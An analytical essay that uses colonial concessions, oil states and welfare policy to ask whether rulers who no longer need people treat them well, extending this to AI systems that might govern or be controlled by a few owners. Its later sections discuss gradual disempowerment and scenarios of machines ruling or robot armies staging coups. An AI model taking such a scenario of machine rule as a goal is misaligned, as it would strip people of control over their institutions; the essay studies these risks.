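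The usual estimate is that the Congo lost ten million people, about half its population, between 1880 and 1920. Lowes and Montero cite this figure but don't test it. It covers the whole country, not only the concessions, and includes deaths from epidemics. The historian Adam Hochschild also counts children who were never born because the birth rate collapsed. Nobody took a proper census before the 1920s, and some demographers think the loss was much smaller. The evidence for the violence itself is much better, since it comes from company records, missionaries and testimony collected by the British consul Roger Casement.

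### What the concessions left behind

Economists can estimate Abir's effects by comparing people on either side of its old border. The method works if the two sides were alike before the company came and if nobody drew the border with local differences in mind. In the northern Congo, Leopold's officials drew borders along the edges of river basins because they knew almost nothing else about the interior. Lowes and Montero checked that rainfall, soil, disease, population and exposure to the slave trade did not change suddenly at the border. They then compared the two sides using household surveys from 2007 and 2014.

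A century after the companies left, people just inside the old concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, in a region where the average is about five. They were about 26% less wealthy, judging by what their households owned, and women and children were shorter for their age. The direction of these results held up under many checks, including a comparison with the edges of other river basins, but their size is less certain. Given the margin of error, the schooling gap could be anywhere from two months to two and a half years.

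The companies had replaced or killed chiefs who wouldn't enforce the quotas, and the effect on village government seems to have lasted. Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in Gemena. Colonial officials founded the town after the rubber period, and people from both sides of the border have since settled there. Those whose families came from the concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to say that their home village elected its chief. They also described chiefs who did less about roads, schools and disputes.

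The same people reported more trust in others and more support for sharing income. Lowes and Montero suggest that families learned to rely on one another when their chiefs could no longer protect them. The experiments only partly support this. People from the concessions gave away no more of their own money than others did, but when they could take some of a partner's earnings, they took about 5 percentage points more. That could reflect a belief in sharing or less respect for other people's earnings.

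People in Gemena whose families came from the concessions had nearly the same income and education as their neighbours. The damage therefore seems to depend more on living in the villages than on family origin, so people who left escaped much of it.

### Bananas in Costa Rica

The United Fruit Company, an American firm, grew bananas in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984 on a concession that covered about 9% of the country. Costa Rica was an independent state with its own courts, so the company didn't govern as the East India Company did. But workers had to live on the plantation, where the company was the only employer and ran the housing, shops, schools and hospitals.

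Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020), in *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, found a stretch of the company's boundary that the government had redrawn in 1904 to settle a dispute. It roughly follows a river but bends around plots that people already owned, so some company land lies across the river from the rest. The land is much the same on both sides of the boundary. Costa Rican censuses from 1973 to 2011 don't record income consistently, so the two economists counted a household as poor if it lacked decent housing, sanitation, schooling for its children, or enough earners to support it.

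Over the whole period, about 48% of households in the area were poor, and households on former company land were 12.4 percentage points less likely to be. The advantage was largest in 1973, while the company was still there, and by 2011 it had shrunk by 56%. *Supplement to “Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development”* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022) extended the comparison to every part of the border with similar land on both sides and found a gap of 10.3 points. Incomes were an estimated 9.6% higher on the company's side. When Méndez and Van Patten moved the border a few kilometres in either direction as a test, the difference vanished.

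The most likely cause is what the company built. It spent more per pupil and per patient than the government did, in some cases twice as much, and it mostly restricted its schools and medical care to its workers and their families. Its own reports show that it did this to keep workers. In 1922 its medical department complained that workers stayed only until they were healthy and had a little money, then went home or moved on. Many could earn good wages in the coffee harvest. A 1925 report recommended gardens, schools and entertainment for married men's families, because the company had to "take an interest in our people" if it hoped to keep them.

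The company's generosity had limits. In the economists' model of the labour market, a company that is the only local employer keeps wages low and compensates workers mostly with schools and hospitals, which they lose if they leave, whereas they could take saved wages with them. In 1934 about 10,000 banana workers went on strike over pay and conditions, so many people who lived with these amenities didn't consider them enough.

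The region was also nearly empty before the company arrived, with 545 inhabitants on the whole Caribbean coast of Costa Rica in 1864. Unlike the people of Bengal or the Congo, most of the company's workers had moved to the region for the job, many of them from Jamaica, so they had already judged it better than what they had at home.

### Sugar in Java

In Java the Dutch used force and still left behind places that are richer today. From the early 1830s to the 1870s the colonial government made peasants grow sugar cane, which 94 Dutch factories refined for export. At its height, the wider system of forced farming brought in more than a third of the Dutch government's revenue. The Dutch had too few officials to supervise more than ten thousand villages, so they gave village heads more power over land and labour, and paid them according to how much cane their villages grew.

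Dell and Olken (2018), in *The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy*, asked whether the factories made a lasting difference. A factory needed a river and enough cane land around it, and it couldn't be too close to the next one. Many arrangements of factories would have met these conditions, so they generated 1,000 of them and compared places near the real factories with places near the hypothetical ones.

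Households within a few kilometres of where a sugar factory was actually built now consume about 10% more per person than those over ten kilometres away. They are less likely to farm and more likely to work in manufacturing or shops. The areas near the factories had more roads and railways in 1900, and more electricity and high schools in 1980. Most of the factories have gone, but the food industries that grew up around them often remain.

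Dell and Olken compared the growers' villages separately, because living near a factory is different from having to supply it. They used a handwritten list in a Dutch archive to map the area where villages had to grow cane. People just inside its border now have more education than people just outside and are no poorer. Their villages also own 10 to 15% more communal land, and the income from it may have helped build schools.

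Life was harder for the people who grew the cane. Pim de Zwart, Daniel Gallardo-Albarrán and Auke Rijpma reported in 2022 that death rates in Java rose with the amount of labour the government demanded. They estimated that mortality in the late 1870s would have been 10 to 30% higher if the government had not abolished the system. In 1849 and 1850, famine killed or drove out much of the population of two districts in central Java. In MIT's *The complex effects of colonial rule in Indonesia*, Olken says his research isn't an argument that Dutch rule was good for the people of the time.

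### Officials and princes in India

The British governed much of India through their own officials and left the rest to Indian princes, who ran their states' internal affairs under British supervision. Lakshmi Iyer found in *The Long-term Impact of Colonial Rule* (2002) that the British preferred to annex land with good agricultural potential, so a simple comparison of the two areas makes rule by British officials look better than it was.

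Iyer got round this by using a policy of the governor-general Lord Dalhousie. Between 1848 and 1856, when a prince died without a natural heir, the British could refuse to recognise an adopted son and take the state. They took Jhansi and Nagpur this way. Whether a prince had a son when he died was largely luck and had little to do with how fertile his land was. The published version, *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer 2010), reports that after independence the directly ruled areas had significantly fewer schools, health centres and roads than indirectly ruled ones.

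Private investment is also 8 to 10% lower on the directly ruled side of the old borders, according to a comparison of neighbouring districts by Kundu and Vats (2025) in *The Geography of Corporate Investment*. They argue that direct rule had destroyed established business organisations in the cotton industry. An analysis from the Cato Institute found that poorer areas under direct rule were catching up at about 2% a year, compared with nearly 6% in the former princely states.

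One possible reason is that a British district officer moved on after a few years, while a prince expected to leave his state to his son. The British could also depose a prince who governed very badly. But Iyer's study depends on a small number of princes who died within one eight-year period. The effects also don't seem to be permanent. Iyer later extended her data and concluded that the right policies can make them fade.

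People do not always do better when foreigners rule through local leaders. The Congo companies also used this kind of indirect rule, but their version had little else in common with Britain's in India. An Indian prince had his own state to look after, and the British would normally leave him in place if he kept order and stayed loyal, whereas a Congolese chief had a rubber quota and a sentry who might kill him.

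### Islands and the wind

In 2009, James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote studied about 80 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian oceans to find out whether a longer colonial period made a place richer or poorer. In the age of sail, Europeans reached some islands sooner because of the prevailing winds, which should have little effect on an island's income now. Feyrer and Sacerdote therefore used wind to separate the effect of colonial rule from the possibility that Europeans chose the better islands.

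An extra century as a colony was associated with about 40% higher income per person today. Years after 1700 helped more than earlier ones, and years under American, British, French or Dutch rule helped more than years under Spanish or Portuguese rule.

This result has little to do with how colonised people lived, though defenders of empire like it. The study compares the incomes of people who live on the islands now. On many Caribbean islands, the original inhabitants were nearly all dead within a few generations, and today's population descends largely from Africans whom the colonisers enslaved. Some of the richer islands, such as Martinique and Guam, still belong to France or the United States and receive money from them. Europeans or Americans had colonised every island in the sample at some point, so Feyrer and Sacerdote could compare long colonial periods only with shorter ones.

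### Why the results differ

United Fruit and the Congo companies both badly needed workers. United Fruit had to attract them, because they could go back to the coffee harvest instead. Abir, one of the Congo companies, could send a sentry to make people work. It also kept its own village censuses, forced people to stay where they were, and held chiefs responsible for migrants who missed their quotas. The companies' need for labour therefore did not protect the Congolese, because they could not refuse to work.

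Evidence from within Costa Rica supports this. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten used the suitability of nearby land for coffee to estimate how well workers could have done elsewhere. Company districts where workers had better alternatives in 1973 had less poverty in 2000 and 2011. In the published article, *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, the company's investment also rises with workers' ability to move. Their 2020 model implies that United Fruit raised welfare in Costa Rica by 2.9%, but would have lowered it by 6% if workers had been half as mobile. The 6% is hypothetical and only as reliable as the model, though it rests on the simple idea that people who can't leave have to accept less.

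The historian Prasannan Parthasarathi has argued that weavers in eighteenth-century South India bargained well because they could return a merchant's advance and work for someone else, or move to another ruler's territory. Once the East India Company had political power, it used that power to hold them to their contracts, and their position got worse. In Bengal, the famine had something like the opposite effect. So many cultivators had died or fled that landlords began to lure tenants from one another with lower rents.

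Freedom to leave can't explain Java, however. Javanese peasants had no more choice about growing cane than the Congolese had about collecting rubber, yet their descendants are better off than their neighbours. Broadstreet's *Colonial Era Concessions and Present Day Development*, which compares several of these studies, points to investment as well as coercion and mobility. Cane is heavy and spoils quickly, so the Dutch had to build factories and railways near the fields. Wild rubber needed only collectors and a river for transport. Peru fits the same explanation. Under the *mita*, the Spanish made villages there send a seventh of their adult men to distant mines for more than two centuries. Melissa Dell found that households in those areas still consume less, and that more of their children are stunted.

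The answer seems to depend on the generation. How a ruler treated living people depended heavily on whether it could force them to stay and work, while what their great-grandchildren inherited depended more on whether it had built anything useful there. In Costa Rica, the ruler could not force people to stay and work, and it built useful things. In the Congo, it could force them and built nothing useful. In Java, it could force them but did build useful things. This reading is plausible, but these cases are too few to rule out others.

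Another explanation is that each study measures the difference between the two sides of a line, so the result also depends on conditions on the other side. United Fruit looks good partly because the government's schools and hospitals nearby were poor. The Dutch factories look good beside villages that had almost no roads in 1830. Beside better-served neighbours, the same company might have looked very bad.

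### What the studies cannot show

These studies all compare people who are alive now, or were a few decades ago, so they leave out those who died earlier. Leaving out the dead can make a disaster look like progress. Suppose a famine kills a third of the people in a district and total output falls by a fifth. The survivors then have 20% more per person than before, and an economist who arrived later and measured only income per person would record an improvement. None of these studies makes so crude a mistake, and they can find lasting harm, as in the Congo. But a good result for descendants is no evidence that the people who did the work lived well.

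Most of these studies also compare one kind of foreign rule with another. The villages just outside Abir's concession were also under Leopold's rule. The Dutch controlled all of Java, and the Indian princes answered to the British. Dell and Olken say they don't estimate the effect of colonialism in general, because nobody knows what Java would have been like if the Dutch had stayed away. Costa Rica is the exception, since the people outside the plantation lived in an ordinary independent country, though legally the people on the plantation did too.

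Comparing neighbours also misses anything that affected both. If the Dutch took money out of the whole of Java, villages with and without factories would all be poorer, and the difference between them wouldn't show it. A comparison like this wouldn't show the effects of losing self-government either, because everyone in a colony lost it at once.

Finally, higher income is not evidence of consent. A banana worker in Costa Rica could quit, but he couldn't vote the managers out. Elsewhere the company's power went further. In December 1928 Colombian soldiers shot striking United Fruit workers at Ciénaga, and estimates of the dead range from a few dozen to well over a thousand. In 1954 the CIA helped overthrow the elected president of Guatemala, who had been taking the company's unused land to redistribute it. A Guatemalan peasant who had hoped for some of that land lost that chance, along with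 the government he had voted for. A study of housing and sanitation along part of the Costa Rican border can't measure either loss.

The table compares the cases. The last column is a judgement about the evidence, not about how good or bad the ruler was.

| Case | Who ruled | Could people leave? | Measured effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal, from 1765 | East India Company | Some fled, and their neighbours had to pay their taxes | Between about 1.2 and 10 million deaths in the famine of 1770 | High that the famine was terrible, low for the number and for the company's share of the blame |
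| Northern Congo, 1892–1906 | Abir and Anversoise, with Leopold's army behind them | Hardly at all | About 1.4 fewer years of schooling and 26% less wealth a century later | Very high for the violence, fairly high for lasting harm, low for its exact size |
| Costa Rica, 1899–1984 | United Fruit, within an independent state | Yes | Poverty 10 to 12 percentage points lower | Fairly high for this border, low for the company's other countries |
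| Java, 1830s–1870s | Dutch officials, through village heads | Only by giving up their land | Consumption about 10% higher near old factories, but more deaths at the time | Fairly high for the later gain, moderate for the deaths |
| India, until 1947 | British officials or Indian princes | Usually, if they could afford to | Fewer schools, clinics and roads under officials, and 8 to 10% less investment | Moderate, and the gap may be closing |
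| About 80 islands | Several empires | Enslaved people could not | Income about 40% higher for each extra century as a colony | Moderate for today's incomes, very low for how colonised people lived |

The table gives reason to ask whether people under machine rule could refuse or leave, and whether they would have anywhere better to go, but none of its percentages can be used as a forecast.

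## Whether rulers who do not need their subjects treat them well

Nearly every ruler in the human precedents needed people. United Fruit and the Congo companies both needed workers; United Fruit built hospitals because its workers could leave, while the Congo companies hired riflemen to stop theirs from leaving. Firms also need customers, the Spanish in Mexico needed miners and allies, and states need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Machines capable of governing might fill all of these roles themselves. This difference bears more directly on the cause of good treatment than any other, because rulers have often looked after people in order to get something from them.

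Nobody has observed a ruler who needed no humans. But some rulers have needed the support of very few people, and others have had income that hardly depended on their subjects' work, so we can see what happened when rulers needed people less.

### Whose support keeps a ruler in power

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues gave a general account of this in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*. Their selectorate theory assumes that rulers want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with some part in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the smaller group whose support he needs to stay in office. The winning coalition is around half the voters in a democracy, but it might be forty generals and police chiefs in a dictatorship.

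Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year to spend on his supporters. If he needs 100 of them, he can give each one $1 million, and none of them would rather have a new water system. If he needs 5 million, an equal share is only $20, and clean water is worth more than that to almost all of them. So he builds the water system, which also serves people who never supported him. On this theory, rulers provide public services because that is the cheapest way to pay a large coalition. Bueno de Mesquita has illustrated this with Leopold II, whose reign brought limits on child labour and votes for working men in Belgium, where he had to work with an elected parliament, while in the Congo he needed only his agents and soldiers.

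The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than this example suggests. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the original support disappears once the tests control properly for democracy. Most countries with large winning coalitions also have courts and free newspapers, so it is hard to tell how much of the good treatment is due to coalition size.

Even the worst dictators have needed people to carry guns and keep files. Machines could take over both jobs. If the machines served a few humans, the winning coalition (the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power) might shrink to whoever gave them orders. If the machines ruled by themselves, it might contain no humans. Selectorate theory then offers no reason for the ruler to spend anything on ordinary people. But the theory doesn't cover rulers who care about their subjects, and a machine might care about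 them.

### Rulers who live on oil

A government that owns oil wells can collect a huge income with a few thousand workers, many of them foreign, so oil states are the closest thing to a test of how rulers treat subjects they do not need. Political scientists use the term "resource curse" for the harm that may result. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum keeps authoritarian governments in power for longer, increases some kinds of corruption and is sometimes associated with violent conflict in poorer countries. The usual explanation is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and buy supporters.

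Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim about democracy in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Most earlier studies had compared oil countries with other countries over a few decades. Those countries differ in many ways besides oil, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because its government kept other industries from growing. Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and asked whether it became more authoritarian as it came to rely more on resources. In general it didn't, and in many of their tests, greater reliance on resources went with slightly less authoritarian government.

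In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis on the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Before 1918 no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year, and until about 1970 a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, or five times as often if only the larger producers count as oil countries. Haber and Menaldo had noticed that resource-rich states became somewhat more democratic over time, but Andersen and Ross point out that states without oil changed much more.

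This seems a good answer, and it fits fairly well with the idea that rulers treat their subjects better when they need them, because oil began to matter for democracy only when the money started going to rulers. But the evidence covers only a few decades, including the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, when several countries with little oil became democracies for reasons unrelated to oil. Some of the gap in democracy between countries with and without much oil may therefore have other causes.

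A say in decisions is only one of the six measures, and the findings on health and schooling are less clear. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reports that most studies find worse health and education in countries with large resource incomes. Many of these studies compare oil states with equally rich states that have no oil. That makes the oil states look bad, because without oil they would have been much poorer. The few studies that avoid this mistake find that resources improve health and education on average.

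### A small model of what a ruler spends

A short calculation shows how need and concern could each lead a ruler to spend money on people. Suppose he spends g on each person, for example on schools and clinics. Healthy, educated people produce more, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A simple way to write this is to set output per person at A√g, where A stands for how productive people are. Spending four times as much then doubles their output. The ruler takes a share t in tax, so he gains tA√g. He may also care about people for their own sake, which makes their welfare worth w√g to him. Each unit of spending costs him c. His net gain per person is:

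(tA + w)√g − cg

He does best to keep spending until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs. One more unit brings in (tA + w)/(2√g), so he stops where that equals c, and the best level of spending is:

g = ((tA + w)/2c)²

The table sets the tax share t at 0.3 throughout.

| People and ruler | Productivity A | Concern w | Cost c | Spending g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive people, ruler who doesn't care | 100 | 0 | 1 | 225 |
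| Much less productive people, same ruler | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Productive people, ruler who cares a little | 100 | 3 | 1 | 272.25 |
| People who produce nothing, ruler who doesn't care | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| People who produce nothing, ruler who cares a little | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |
| People who produce nothing, ruler who cares a lot | 0 | 30 | 1 | 225 |

The units are arbitrary, and the hundredfold drop between the first two rows depends on the choice of a square root. More importantly, the formula adds need (tA) and concern (w) together, so either one can replace the other. When people produce nothing, spending depends entirely on concern. In this example, w must rise from 0 to 30 to keep spending where it was.

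The model also suggests why a ruler's past conduct is a poor guide. While people are productive, an indifferent ruler spends 225 on each of them and a slightly caring one about 272, a difference that outsiders could easily miss. Once people produce nothing, they spend 0 and 2.25. A ruler who cared a great deal would stand out, since with w at 30 he would spend 900. But a company or government that treats people decently today may care a little or not at all, and we might find out which only after it stopped needing anyone.

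The formula leaves out several things. A ruler who has to win elections gains from spending on people who produce nothing, so the formula would need another term alongside tA and w. Fear of revolt can also give a ruler a reason to spend, though spending more doesn't always make conflict less likely. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while giving away a small share can trigger it. A law might also set a minimum level of spending, provided that somebody can enforce it. Other omissions make the model's results too optimistic. The model assumes that a ruler must spend money on people to get work out of them. United Fruit had to do this, but the Congo companies did not. Educated people can also be dangerous to a dictator, so he may want to spend less on schools than their effect on revenue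 would justify.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Two recent arguments about AI amount to predictions of what happens as A falls towards zero. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its own institutions even if no AI system ever seized power. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. So the economy is mostly people making things for other people, and it serves them tolerably well even when nobody intends it to.

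States depend on citizens for taxes, which gives them a reason to educate those citizens. They also depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to shoot, and on officials, who use their discretion when a rule would produce an absurd result. AI could replace each of these groups for ordinary reasons such as cost, speed and rivalry with other countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to have less effect, because a government that needs little from voters can ignore them with little consequence.

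The obvious remedy is for the state to tax the companies that own the machines and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues object that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who live on these payments depend heavily on a government that does not need them economically. A person who accepts $30 a day from an AI government is in this position.

They distinguish a mild outcome from a severe one. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or even get richer, but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and housing in a booming economy because machines outbid them for land and energy. The argument about incentives doesn't settle which outcome is more likely, because that depends on concern for people, the law and prices.

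In their essays The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine tell a similar story in which humans remain in charge, at least for a while. They think governments and big companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. AI that can do any job removes the first reason and weakens the second. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government that will never tax the pupils' wages has little reason to pay for the school. Drago and Laine present AI as worse than oil in this respect. Oil eventually runs out, so a sensible ruler of an oil state educates his people for that day, and meanwhile he needs humans to run his ministries and army.

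Both arguments do better on the test for analogies than most comparisons, since each includes a specific cause and a reason the target case would lack it. Their weak point is the size of the effect attributed to that cause. Drago and Laine write as if w were zero for anyone with power. But abolitionists, and the voters who supported them, ended slavery in the British Empire at considerable cost to taxpayers, so w can't always be zero.

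### If the stingy state wins

Competition might keep even rulers who care about their subjects from treating them well. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece, describes two imaginary countries run by AI, in which humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's every wish. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger and may eventually conquer the first and get rid of its own humans too.

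The idea has some support in history. Kulveit and colleagues and The Intelligence Curse both rely on a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, which argues that states can't freely choose how to treat people because they have to keep up with their rivals. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power became less concentrated. On this view, people in rich countries have been lucky that for about two centuries the strongest states have been the ones with educated, healthy and fairly free populations, and AI might end that.

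How far a generous state would fall behind a rival depends on whether it promises its people a share of output or a fixed amount. Suppose two states start out equal, each would grow by 10% a year if it reinvested all its output, and the rival does so. If the generous state gives its people 20% of output each year, it grows by 8% a year, and after fifty years its rival is 2.5 times its size. If it instead promises them a fixed amount, equal to 20% of output at the start, that amount becomes a smaller share of output as the economy grows. After fifty years the state is still about 80% of its rival's size, and it falls no further behind. Many countries have survived next to neighbours that were larger by a much wider margin.

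So competition threatens a rising standard of living more than it threatens a decent fixed one. The calculation assumes that the generous state survives the early years, when the burden is heaviest. It also assumes that a small lead doesn't become decisive, which might be wrong if machines can improve themselves quickly. Rivals could agree on a minimum to spend on people, much as countries agree on minimum tax rates, though they would need a way to check that everyone complied.

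### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Oil-rich rulers do not all neglect their people, so how rulers treat their subjects must depend on more than whether they need them. Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat from the 1970s until well after 1995. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments live on oil, which is very hard to reconcile with the Omani figures.

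Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s, left-wing rebels in Oman tried to overthrow the government, and Sultan Qaboos responded with schools and clinics as well as soldiers. Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide. In oil-rich countries where an organised movement tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years was about 15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Separatist movements had no such consistent effect, presumably because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own country. Poor states facing a similar rebellion showed no gain either, since they couldn't pay for more schooling.

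The estimate for secondary schools comes from only nine countries, and repression increased along with welfare. But the Omani government kept paying for schools and clinics long after the left-wing movements had disappeared in the late 1970s. Welfare states are hard to dismantle once people expect them. This mildly supports the hope that ordinary people could secure a good arrangement while they can still threaten their rulers, and that it would last. The Intelligence Curse is more pessimistic, arguing that a ruler who gave in to a threat can return to repression once the threat has gone, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might make revolts hopeless.

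The Gulf states also show that being needed for work is little guarantee of good treatment. Eibl notes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East* that the oil-rich Gulf regimes with few workers of their own have all built generous welfare systems. These mostly serve citizens, who get free health care and education, subsidies and often a comfortable government job. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, however, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work. For decades the *kafala* sponsorship system tied each migrant to one employer, who could stop him from changing jobs. Qatar abolished much of this system in 2020 and set a minimum wage of about $275 a month the next year, but human rights groups still report unpaid wages and confiscated passports.

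So migrants, whose work the rulers need, get much less than citizens, whose work the rulers hardly need. Each migrant is easy to replace, and the police can deport anyone who organises a strike. Citizens are relatively few, share a religion and family ties with the rulers, and could cause serious trouble. Migrants still come because the pay is better than at home, and in that narrow sense many of them gain.

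Optimists hope ordinary people under machine rule would live like Qatari citizens, supported in comfort by a workforce that asks for nothing. That would last only as long as the rulers still saw them as members of society. Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship since 2024, and many of them lost their jobs or benefits with it, though they had not become any less productive.

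### Pensioners, disabled people and Norwegians

Welfare states spend a great deal on people who will never pay much tax again. Italy, for example, spends about 16% of its national income on public pensions. This spending can't be an investment in future workers, and it looks like strong evidence that people do well without being needed.

But pensioners have other kinds of power. They vote, and in the 2024 American election about three quarters of citizens over 65 did so, compared with about half of those under 25. They also have children who would have to support them without pensions, and workers expect to grow old themselves. A government that abolished pensions would therefore anger the workers it needs. This anger would no longer protect pensioners if machines did all the work, because the government would not need workers.

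Disabled people who can't work are a better test, because they are fewer and have less political influence. In the European Union, roughly 29% of disabled people are at risk of poverty or social exclusion, compared with about 18% of others. They live worse than their neighbours but far better than they would if governments paid only for what was useful, so concern or law must account for some of the support they get.

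This protection failed in 1940 and 1941, when the Nazi government gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people after years of propaganda about what they cost the taxpayer. Protests by relatives and clergy helped stop the gassing, although doctors went on killing patients by other means. The regime could not simply ignore the protesters, because it needed them and their sons for the war. Humans under a machine government might have no relatives the government needed.

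Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, when *The Intelligence Curse* appeared. The country was already a stable democracy with honest officials when companies found the oil, and its voters made sure the money went into a common fund. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) names Botswana as another success. Botswana has held elections since before its diamond mines opened, and in 2024 its voters removed a party that had governed for 58 years.

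These countries show that votes can protect people where the economic incentive is weak, but not that votes would be enough if there were no incentive at all. No democracy has yet had a government that needed its citizens only for their votes. The Norwegian government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, so most of the rest still has to come from people and businesses that do other work. It also relies on Norwegians to staff the army, police and courts.

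### Ownership and law without mutual need

Adam Smith wrote that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest and not from his benevolence. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on an internet forum about AI, is about what happens to customers who have nothing to offer him. In its scenario, about 10,000 people own all the advanced AI systems and robots. They could trade with each other and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Strikes would be useless, because nobody would want the strikers' labour, and robot soldiers wouldn't hesitate to shoot people.

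One reader answered that governments collect taxes by threatening force, not by relying on kindness, and that they could also own the machines themselves. Rich people depend on the law as much as everyone else, since their fortunes are mostly legal titles that are worthless unless police and courts enforce them. If AI systems reliably did what the law required, legal rights might be more secure than they are today, when a general can change sides. The reader also doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive 60% of income.

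The essay's author replied that institutions might last for a while out of inertia, until powerful people gradually discovered they could break the rules without suffering for it. Another reader added that one person in full control of an army of machines could stage a coup without recruiting plotters who might reveal the plan.

Much of this disagreement is about whom the machines would obey. If each soldier-robot obeyed a court as well as a president, citizens might keep their protection even when their rulers no longer needed them. If it obeyed whoever held a password, the law would protect people only for as long as that person chose. Designers could in principle settle this, and people can press for a good design while they still have influence. A good design would help much less if the machines made the decisions themselves, because they would then need their own reason to respect the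 court.

Alaska gives some idea of how secure a share in common wealth is. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. The next governor won office partly by promising to restore it, but the legislature has mostly kept the dividend below the old formula. Alaskans could at least vote against the politicians responsible for the cut. A share that people owned and could defend in court would be safer, but ordinary people own very little of the companies that build AI.

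Ownership doesn't always preserve influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who held most of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost their dominance to manufacturers. Many of those landowners still lived very comfortably, though, and plenty of people would accept losing influence on those terms.

### If looking after people becomes very cheap

The most hopeful reply is that machines could produce so much that supporting humanity would cost almost nothing, which in the model means a lower c. When c is 1, a ruler who cares only a little (w = 3) gives people who produce nothing 2.25 units each. If c falls to 0.1, he gives them 225 each, as much as the indifferent ruler gave productive people. But if w is zero, he gives them nothing at any c above zero.

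Paying everyone on Earth $30 a day would cost about $90 trillion a year, roughly half of what the world now produces. If machines made the economy a hundred times larger, the same payments would take about 0.5% of output. A ruler with even a slight preference for keeping people alive and comfortable would spend that much.

Rich countries already face a similar choice about poor foreigners, whom they mostly don't need. In 2024 they gave about a third of one per cent of their national income in aid, less than half the United Nations target, and several of the largest donors made deep cuts the following year. Yet the American programme against HIV has, by official estimates, saved about 25 million lives for a tiny part of the federal budget. These examples suggest that even a little concern can help people a great deal, but also that donors may cut even cheap help when they don't depend on the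 people who receive it.

Some things might also become more expensive. People need farmland, fresh water and a climate they can survive in, and a machine economy might want the same land for solar panels or data centres. Because c depends on the best other use the ruler has for those resources, it could rise even while factories made nearly free goods. Scientific American suggests that machines, which don't need oxygen or organic food, might do most of their growing elsewhere in the solar system and leave the Earth to us. That would suit everyone if leaving took fewer of the machines' resources than staying.

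*The Intelligence Curse* accepts that abundance would reduce the harm, but argues that greed and rivalry have no natural limit and that people without power can't count on any arrangement to last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that people could stay numerous and prosperous while losing all influence over where civilisation goes. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain that influence. A prosperous population that could still replace its rulers has lost much less than one that couldn't, even if their current incomes are equal.

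### How fast people would stop being needed

Some of the newest work concerns the transition. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that writers on gradual disempowerment describe a society sliding towards disaster, with one loss of influence leading to the next and hardly any opposition. He argues that real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight, and that they may start well before the technology arrives. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity, meaning a break in social life that people cause by expecting superintelligence.

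Oman's history supports Jedlička's argument, since its rulers became generous after people rebelled. But he acknowledges that conflict could lead to many different outcomes. Owners who feared riots might automate the police sooner. His criticism is therefore a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but not a reason to expect a good ending.

Resistance also depends on having time. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which the speed of replacement depends on how well humans and machines work together. Roughly, if mixed teams outperform both all-human and all-machine firms, companies gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. If mixing works badly, the economy splits into human firms and machine firms, and a small improvement in AI can put all the human firms in an industry out of business at once. In the second case, workers have hardly any warning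 and might not strike until employers no longer need their labor.

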